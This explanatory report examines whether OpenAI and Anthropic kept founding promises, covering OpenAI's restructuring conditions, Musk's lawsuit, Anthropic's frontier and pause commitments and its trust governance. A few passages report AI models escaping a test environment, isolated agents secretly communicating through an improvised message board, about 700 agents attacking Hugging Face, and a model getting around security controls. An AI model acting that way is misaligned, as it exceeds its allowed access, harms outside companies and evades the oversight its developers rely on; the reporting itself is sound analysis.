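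On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, it answered a petition from nonprofit groups in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that some of the petition's arguments were the same as Musk's.

Some critics thought the new plan was still too weak. Tech Policy Press pointed out that Delaware law lets a PBC's directors choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit appointed them, so the PBC's own certificate had to give the mission priority. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked the two officials to reject the plan, arguing that OpenAI had in effect been a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

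Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Bonta's office investigated for a year and a half before it settled, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI's memorandum with California is dated October 27, 2025. The next day, Delaware issued its statement and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

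### What the two states required

The two agreements are nearly identical. Their main conditions are:

- The nonprofit has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not be a director of the PBC but can attend all its board meetings.
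- The nonprofit must give the attorneys general advance notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the PBC, a change in the PBC's mission, or a cut in its own special rights. In California the notice period is 21 days, and the requirement also covers moving either headquarters out of the state.
- The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The nonprofit can appoint directors because it holds special shares called Class N. The California Attorney General agreed that the nonprofit's control would last as long as it held these shares, and that its board could decide to give them up. The nonprofit can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's certificate lets shareholders remove them too, by a two-thirds vote and up to a third of the board in any twelve months. When the nonprofit held 26% of the shares, the other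 holders would have needed about 90% of their own votes to remove a director it supported. That protection weakens as new share sales reduce the nonprofit's percentage.

The mission has priority only on safety and security, so directors may weigh investors' interests when they decide on prices, lobbying or acquisitions. Altman told Congress in 2023 that the for-profit was "fully controlled by the Nonprofit", which had to put its mission first in everything. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security" or the contract that gives the committee its right of approval. Outsiders therefore can't tell, for example, whether the committee had to approve OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

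### The first year under the conditions

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 terms of the agreements in early September 2026. It judged that OpenAI had complied with five and presumed that it had complied with eight more. It called three "potentially noncompliant", one partly met and one uncertain, and could not yet judge the remaining two. The coalition had opposed the restructuring, so it had a strong incentive to report any clear breach it found.

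| Condition | Evidence from the first year | Does it show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| A second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano joined on September 9, 2026. Nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards | No |
| Mission-only decisions on safety | OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked another company | Not without evidence of what the directors considered |
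| The committee's power to halt releases | Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested two delays | No |
| A majority of independent directors | Altman is the only employee on the board, but several others have business ties to OpenAI | Not on the agreed definition |
| Staff and resources for the nonprofit | No public sign of staff who help it oversee the PBC | Not without evidence that the PBC refused a request |
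| An annual public report | None by early September | Not at that point, as the first year had not ended |

The most serious item is the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Reports in August added that AI agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

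This is strong evidence of poor safety management but only weak evidence of a breach. The condition restricts what directors may consider, and they can make a bad decision while considering only the mission. Minutes or emails showing that directors had worried about revenue or a launch date would be much better evidence. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Bonta's office has announced an investigation of the incident, and the office is better placed than any campaigner to obtain such records.

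The report card gives OpenAI a poor mark for the committee's resources and claims that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. The memorandum instead requires the PBC to provide, free of charge, whatever the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final word if they disagree. If the committee has no staff, the nonprofit's directors may not have asked for any. That would be a serious failure of oversight, and possibly a breach of the directors' duties, but the PBC would not have broken this term.

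The condition on independence is even harder to breach, because the PBC's board decides for itself whether a director's outside interests could compromise their judgment. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The report card also cites a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. The attorneys general could have written a stricter definition that automatically disqualified directors with ties like these.

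OpenAI says it is still fundamentally a charity. Its lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, described it in May 2026 as "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization", the Daily Journal reported. Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back when his committee used its authority. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

The two requested delays that Kolter described are some evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values on the business, which weakens a common objection. When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" on the grounds that there was no evidence it had ever done this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The delays don't establish that the committee would block a valuable product for good. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that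 the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", although under the agreements the nonprofit is supposed to have the last word on safety.

### What Musk claimed and why he lost

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. Two main claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman reached the jury:

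- **Breach of charitable trust.** Musk said he had given the money for a nonprofit that would develop AI safely and openly, and that the defendants had used it to build a closed, for-profit business.
- **Unjust enrichment.** He said they had gained from his gifts in a way that it would be unfair to let them keep.

Musk also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach. He wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit* (Goldman, 2026).

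After creating its for-profit arm in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. This was undisputed, and it was one of the best facts for Musk's case. His lawyer Steven Molo compared the move to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

OpenAI (2025) asked the court to end the case before trial, arguing that Musk had no right to sue, that there was no charitable trust, and that he had brought several of his claims too late. On the right to sue, it pointed out that much of his money had gone through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at another charity that legally owns the money once it is donated. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, holding that a donor who creates a charitable trust can enforce it, and left the disputed facts for trial.

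The judge took the public interest in the case seriously from early on. In March 2025 she declined to block the restructuring while the case continued, but offered an early trial because of the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred", Law360 reported. She also indicated that if Musk's gifts had created a trust, she would be inclined to stop OpenAI's business from leaving the nonprofit's control, according to Fortune (2025).

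The case was decided on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring the trust claim, and he filed on August 5, 2024. OpenAI argued that he had known enough to sue well before August 2021. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. This had some support, since there was no evidence that Altman had told him about the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's intellectual property.

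The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI breached one.

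The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Appeals there often take more than a year, and appeals courts rarely overturn a finding of fact supported by substantial evidence. If he won the appeal, the most likely result would be another trial, not a ruling that OpenAI had stolen a charity.

### Who could still bring a case in time

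California's attorney general is in the strongest position to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose. State law generally gives the office ten years to sue over charitable assets, so the deadline for the 2019 transfer would be 2029. Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring, which would make it hard for him to challenge the deal itself. But his agreement depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, and in the memorandum he "reserves all rights and waives none". He could therefore sue over a broken condition, over a later failure by the nonprofit's directors, or over the restructuring if OpenAI had hidden something important.

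Jennings can also sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting the mission, and has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Attorneys general elsewhere have less direct powers. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that a group of 42 began investigating OpenAI in June 2026 over user safety, data practices and child protection. Such an investigation could lead to penalties for harming users, but it is not about OpenAI's charitable purpose.

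A dissenting director might also be able to sue, as the college trustees did in 1964, although OpenAI could argue that Delaware's rules apply instead. Kolter and Christiano have the fewest divided loyalties of the directors because they don't sit on the PBC's board, and they can see documents that outsiders cannot. Suing their colleagues would be an extreme step, but the possibility gives their objections more weight.

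Other early donors would face most of Musk's difficulties. They could argue that the October 2025 restructuring was a new breach, which might give them until October 2028 to sue under the same three-year limit. They would still have to prove that their gifts came with a specific purpose, and OpenAI would reply that two attorneys general had reviewed the deal and let it proceed.

OpenAI kept its promise of nonprofit control, but only under outside pressure. That control is weaker than Altman described to Congress, because the mission now has absolute priority only on safety and security, and most of the people who are supposed to supervise the PBC also run it. OpenAI's planned stock market listing will test the arrangement further. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N rights and the committee's contract will both remain in force afterward.

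## Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

The promise that people most often attribute to Anthropic is that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Unlike OpenAI's charitable purpose, this promise doesn't appear in any official text. The evidence for it is mostly what a few people remember Dario Amodei telling them, and their accounts don't all agree.

### What people heard

In March 2024, when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models, people began to argue publicly about whether it had promised not to push the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, disclosed what he had understood from Amodei. Gwern then described a similar conversation. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, remembered a looser strategy.

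| Date | Who | Wording | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic, in an essay on AI safety | "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities" progress | Published wish |
| March 2024, about an undated talk | Moskovitz | A commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier" | Memory, as others reported it |
| March 2024, about October 2022 | Gwern | "they would only release access to second-best models" | Memory |
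| March 2024, about the time before he joined | Hubinger | A strategy "more amorphous than that" | Memory |
| About 2024 | Several employees | "never an explicit commitment" | A critic's memory of a conversation |

Moskovitz's comment is no longer online, and nobody has established when he spoke to Amodei. Gwern gave a date and a specific rule, but did so 17 months after the conversation and called his account an "impression". A critic of Anthropic later reported that Nishad Singh, an executive at the crypto exchange FTX who invested in 2022, had understood the same thing as Moskovitz. Because several people have similar memories, it is less likely that one listener misheard. But the accounts differ enough that Amodei may have been describing a strategy rather than stating a rule.

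Anthropic told other investors something very different. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI then available. Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". If it wanted to be one of those companies, it was not planning to keep releasing weaker models than its competitors for long.

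The wish Anthropic published in March 2023 is also weaker in context. Anthropic was explaining why it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable. In the same essay, it argued that it had to work on frontier models because the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and because some safety methods work only on large models. It did write that it must "make every effort to avoid" speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but a reader would still have expected Anthropic to stay near the frontier.

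### Three rules that are easy to confuse

People who say that Anthropic promised not to push the frontier may have any of three rules in mind:

- **Do not advance capabilities.** Anthropic could not train a model better than the best existing one, even if it kept the model to itself.
- **Do not advance them meaningfully.** Small improvements would be acceptable, but not a large jump. This is how people reported Moskovitz's version, and nobody has said how large a jump would count.
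- **Do not release first.** Anthropic could train the best model in the world and study it, but could not offer it to customers until a rival had released something as good. This is Gwern's version.

Anthropic released its first two generations of Claude in March and July 2023. Both were weaker overall than OpenAI's GPT-4, so they fit all three rules as far as outsiders could tell. This doesn't show that Anthropic was deliberately holding back, because the models would also have fit the rules if it had tried to beat GPT-4 and failed.

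When Anthropic announced Claude 3 on March 4, 2024, it said the models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". Its published comparison used GPT-4's original scores, which were a year old, and Anthropic acknowledged in a note that a newer version of GPT-4 had done better on some tests. The strongest Claude 3 model, Opus, then narrowly overtook that newer version in a popular ranking based on users' votes. The lead was small enough to argue that Anthropic had not advanced the frontier "meaningfully", but it is much harder to argue that Anthropic was offering a second-best model when it advertised Claude 3 as the best.

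Later releases removed the remaining doubt about whether Anthropic would push the frontier. In May 2025, it introduced Claude Opus 4 as the world's best coding model. By June 2026, Anthropic had "pole position" in the AI race, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), but the article credited its early focus on business customers, so the lead was more commercial than technical. Anthropic's own rules are better evidence. In November 2026, the company adopted a waiting period for each new model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It would not need this rule if it had been avoiding such models.

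### Did Anthropic benefit from an impression it did not correct?

Critics accuse Anthropic of gaining money, staff and goodwill from people who feared an AI race and thought they were supporting a lab that would not join it. They argue that Amodei had a duty to notice what his supporters believed and correct it, whether or not he used the word "commitment", because he was raising large sums to build a technology he considered dangerous. After the Claude 3 launch, critics asked Anthropic for a statement that either explained the change or apologized for the misunderstanding, but got comments from individual employees instead.

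The charge is hard to prove in the case of investors because we don't know when the assurances were given. If Amodei reassured Moskovitz after the 2021 investment, the assurance cannot have caused it. The charge is easier to support in the case of recruits and outside researchers who helped the company informally. Gwern, for example, sometimes shared research ideas with Anthropic and said after the dispute that he would probably stop for a while.

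Anthropic's defenders reply that the strategy changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a month after Gwern's conversation, and set off the race that holding back was supposed to prevent. From September 2023, under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic tied training and release to its own safety measures, regardless of what its rivals had released. Hubinger described this approach as scaling and deploying "only within the confines of the RSP". Changing course after ChatGPT was reasonable, since a lab that holds back can do little to slow a race other companies are already running.

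But a new written policy corrects an old private assurance only if the people who heard the assurance notice the difference. Gwern, who follows the field closely, concluded from the dispute that the RSP had deserved a more careful reading. Anthropic could easily have told early supporters plainly that its approach had changed.

Some defenders also thought the critics were treating a stated intention as a promise. Critics did this with the sentence in the 2023 essay, but the objection is less convincing for Moskovitz and Gwern, who each drew a similar conclusion from speaking to the chief executive.

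A forum post called *Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the Claude 3 release on its merits. It argues that if OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices and attract most of the investment in AI. With several equal competitors, investors would divide their money because they would not know who would win, and competition would reduce everyone's expected profits. This argument depends on total investment staying roughly fixed or shrinking, but it grew enormously. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 alone raised $81 billion. Nobody can know how much OpenAI would have raised without a strong rival, but having one clearly did not leave it short of money.

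### Amodei's call to slow down

Anthropic began to call publicly for slower frontier AI development in 2026, when it was at or near the frontier. Quartz (2026) reported that in June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, proposed a mechanism that would let leading labs and governments slow or pause development together.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since about the summer. He also thought that a group of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because the models then were too weak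 to teach researchers much about the dangers.

Amodei committed Anthropic to only one of his three steps. It would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The other two steps, which depended on other people, were common standards and limits on the pace of progress among labs in democratic countries, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators could help verify a slowdown but would not cause one.

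Altman responded within about a day, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei’s call to slow down*). He said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Musk posted, "Dario is right." Altman matched only the step that Anthropic was taking alone, so neither company committed to slower progress. Anthropic also planned to publish a framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

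### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned with human intentions "may decline".

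Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept evaluators on its own, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also found that its core business plan was "closing the loop", meaning using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. Investors therefore learned that Anthropic thought it could not compete without the process Amodei wanted to slow. The public benefit stated on the filing's cover, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", gives shareholders no reason to expect Anthropic to stay behind any other lab.

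### What Anthropic did alone in November

On November 30, Amodei announced several steps that did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). These steps went beyond what Mowshowitz had inferred from the S-1 a month earlier.

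In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much the main measures would delay the arrival of AI that can do all AI research and of AI that can do nearly all office work. His estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Who has to act | Estimated median effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later models' capabilities | Anthropic | About 2 weeks for AI research and 4 weeks for office work, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout |
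| Delay of at least six weeks in pretraining | Anthropic | 2 to 3 days, probably a slight underestimate |
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Government | About 2 months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for office work |

The pretraining delay has a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues during it. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Amodei called the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore end them without breaking its word. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

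The steps are still better evidence of restraint than the September essay. Anthropic gave up time in a race in which, by Amodei's account, the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. No incident had forced it to delay, whereas OpenAI had delayed training in September after one of its models got around security controls. The delay did not hurt Anthropic with investors, at least at first; Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares jumped on the news.

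Amodei came closest to addressing the old dispute in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argued that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices more strongly when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He wrote that Anthropic had managed this tension "imperfectly", though he thought its record supported the strategy. In discussing the tension, he did not mention any past intention to let rivals release first.

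Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that a lab can also set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote. They therefore disagree about whether the extra influence from leading justifies the acceleration it causes. Amodei's main evidence is that rivals copy a safety practice after job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. That seems to depend more on being an attractive employer than on having the best model.

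### A verdict for each rule

Anthropic never promised not to advance AI capabilities. Its published strategy required models near the frontier, and the wish it expressed in 2023 not to speed up capabilities progress was too weak to count as a promise, so there is no promise to judge under this rule.

If Amodei made a commitment to Moskovitz that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier, Anthropic later dropped it without announcing this to its early supporters. It is doubtful that Claude 3 broke the commitment, because its lead was small, but Anthropic's models from 2025 and 2026 clearly did.

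The evidence is most specific for the rule against releasing first, and Anthropic's conduct matched that rule until March 2024. If the rule was a promise, Anthropic quietly dropped it with Claude 3. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026. The pause seems similar to the earlier rule, but it is due to end when Anthropic has better safeguards against misuse, whether or not a rival has released an equally capable model.

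## Has Anthropic kept its commitments to pause and to independent control?

Anthropic's most specific promise to restrain itself was the pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company published the first version on September 19, 2023, about two years after its founding, so people who joined or funded it in 2021 could not have relied on that commitment. The pause commitment counts as a founding commitment only because the RSP was one of the first public documents to define how Anthropic would behave.

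Many people still saw the pause as the promise that set Anthropic apart, and PC Gamer called it the company's "defining safety promise". It was specific enough for outsiders to notice if Anthropic broke it, which is rarely true of a pledge to benefit humanity. It also had influence elsewhere. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes frameworks of this kind as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

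### How the pause was supposed to work

The RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea borrowed from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's models in 2023 were at ASL-2. The policy worked like this:

1. Anthropic tested its models at least every three months for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. The tests were supposed to give early warning, with a safety margin large enough for a sixfold increase in scale.
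2. A model that reached a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level. ASL-3 required stronger security against theft of the model and stronger protection against misuse by customers.
3. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to stop until they were. In the company's own words, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

Anthropic had to make a judgment at every step of this promise, because it chose the thresholds, ran the tests and decided whether its safeguards were good enough. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) wrongly describes the promise as categorical, with "no judgment call required".

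In the first version, Anthropic partly addressed this by promising to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. A company that writes the next standard in advance can't tailor it to a model it has already built and wants to sell.

### What changed in each version

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the policy's versions. The latest one it listed at the start of July 2026 was 3.3.

| Version | Date | Main change | Effect on the commitments |
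|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Sept. 19, 2023 | Thresholds, safeguards and the pause | First text |
| 2.0 | Oct. 15, 2024 | Six months between rounds of tests, up from three | Weaker |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New weapons threshold, and two thresholds for AI research instead of one | More detailed |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Weaker |
| 3.0 | Feb. 24, 2026 | Roadmaps and risk reports in place of the unilateral pause | Weaker on pausing, stronger on disclosure |
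| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research, and a statement that Anthropic may still pause | Almost none |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews | Stronger |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Depends on how Anthropic applies it |

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found four ways it had fallen short of the text. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully more dangerous. It deserves credit for publishing the list, but it responded to the late tests by doubling the time allowed.

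By version 2.1, Anthropic had replaced its promise to define the next level in advance with a promise to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. The new promise is looser, because a company can re-evaluate its thresholds without specifying what protection the next level requires. Version 2.1 did describe some more dangerous capabilities, including giving substantial help to a moderately well-funded state weapons program.

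Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect eight days before the company launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released with ASL-3 safeguards. The security standard had previously required Anthropic to guard against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard, but a company can avoid a pause by narrowing a requirement just before it applies.

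### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 removed the commitment to stop if safeguards were not ready. Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that Anthropic had hoped the AI industry would come to agree about the risks, but said this had not happened. The company argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

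*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, which quotes Kaplan, reports that GovAI largely accepted this reasoning. GovAI noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards, and thought an honest constraint was better than a promise the company would not keep. But it warned that many companies had modeled their policies on the RSP and might now take their commitments less seriously.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything.

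Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one of several closely matched labs would do little to slow the others. But this was also true in September 2023, when OpenAI had a stronger model than Anthropic. From version 2.0, Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent protections. It could have kept the pause commitment and used that exception when it applied. Instead it removed the general rule, so it no longer had to justify each exception in public.

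Critics also have reason to be suspicious of the timing, because Anthropic removed the commitment when it was becoming more likely to matter. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause if Anthropic could show that it had dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own, and it had already begun to publish reports on those risks.

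### What replaced it

Anthropic's disclosure commitments became stronger. Version 3.0 requires it to publish both a roadmap with detailed safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave employees more ways to report suspected breaches of the policy. These measures make it easier to criticize Anthropic for taking a risk, but they don't require it to stop.

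Other commitments now depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic will delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It would therefore have no duty to delay if it were in second place, however dangerous its model. According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), the company also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. That promise would not require much if those efforts were poor.

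Some safeguards that Anthropic once required of itself are now recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but every company has that freedom.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals. This weakens the argument that acting alone is pointless, though a delay of about six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in the original policy.

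### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls

Anthropic's board can rewrite the RSP, so the value of any version depends on who chooses the directors. When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, it said five trustees with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose a majority of the board. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation did not make the directors answerable for weighing the public interest, and the company wanted the LTBT to do so.

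According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the LTBT has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. Its appointees did not hold a majority until April 14, seven weeks after version 3.0 took effect, when it added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of its appointees, resigned in May.

The board was then split three to three, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break most ties. The seat was still empty on October 7, when loops urged the trustees to fill it. For more than four months, the LTBT had the power to give its appointees a majority but did not use it.

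The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Four of the five seats were filled when Anthropic filed to go public, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
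- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

Anthropic says the LTBT should have expertise in AI safety, but none of its four trustees is known mainly for work on it. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be good at noticing conflicts of interest, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to tell them whether a model was dangerous. Version 3.2 of the RSP helps by letting the LTBT request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and by requiring regular briefings.

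The LTBT's influence is mostly indirect, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, states that it can stop company decisions. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the S-1 gives the LTBT no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise the company and choose or remove directors, but they can't cancel a product launch themselves.

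### Who has the votes after the share sale

Anthropic has had five classes of stock since its shares began trading in November. The company was valued at about $1.5 trillion when trading began, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% on general matters, split among all the shares | Yes |
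| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The LTBT, which has the only share | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees, excluding the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

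The founders decide nearly everything that goes to shareholders in general, but the LTBT has a majority in the separate vote that elects its four directors. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their Class F share, its votes split the same way as the Class A shares.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Under the old rules, holders of common stock elected two directors and the outside investors elected one. The founders' company can now decide all three elections, so its added power came from the investors, not from the LTBT. A founder who gave away 98% of their shares would still have a say in how the founders' company votes.

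The arrangement protects Anthropic well from ordinary investors. Ortutay quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who says Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Musk's offer because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. A public benefit corporation has more freedom to refuse. With Class F, a buyer also could not win a general shareholder vote unless the founders agreed or were deadlocked. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic's stock but have no general voting rights.

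Investors and suppliers can still put pressure on Anthropic through contracts. According to Zinner, Anthropic's suppliers have rights over when it can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Anthropic had $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year from September 30, out of roughly $900 billion in total, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. A long pause would cut the income it needs to pay for these, and the LTBT's directors would have to take that into account even though no supplier can vote them out.

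### When founders and employees can overrule the LTBT

Critics had long suspected that shareholders could overrule or abolish the LTBT, as *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

As Mowshowitz noted, the founders can now overrule it with the employees' help, presumably through Class E shares. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to use employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The cover page of the S-1 confirms that Class E shares can vote only on "certain limited matters", but does not list them or state how many employees must agree.

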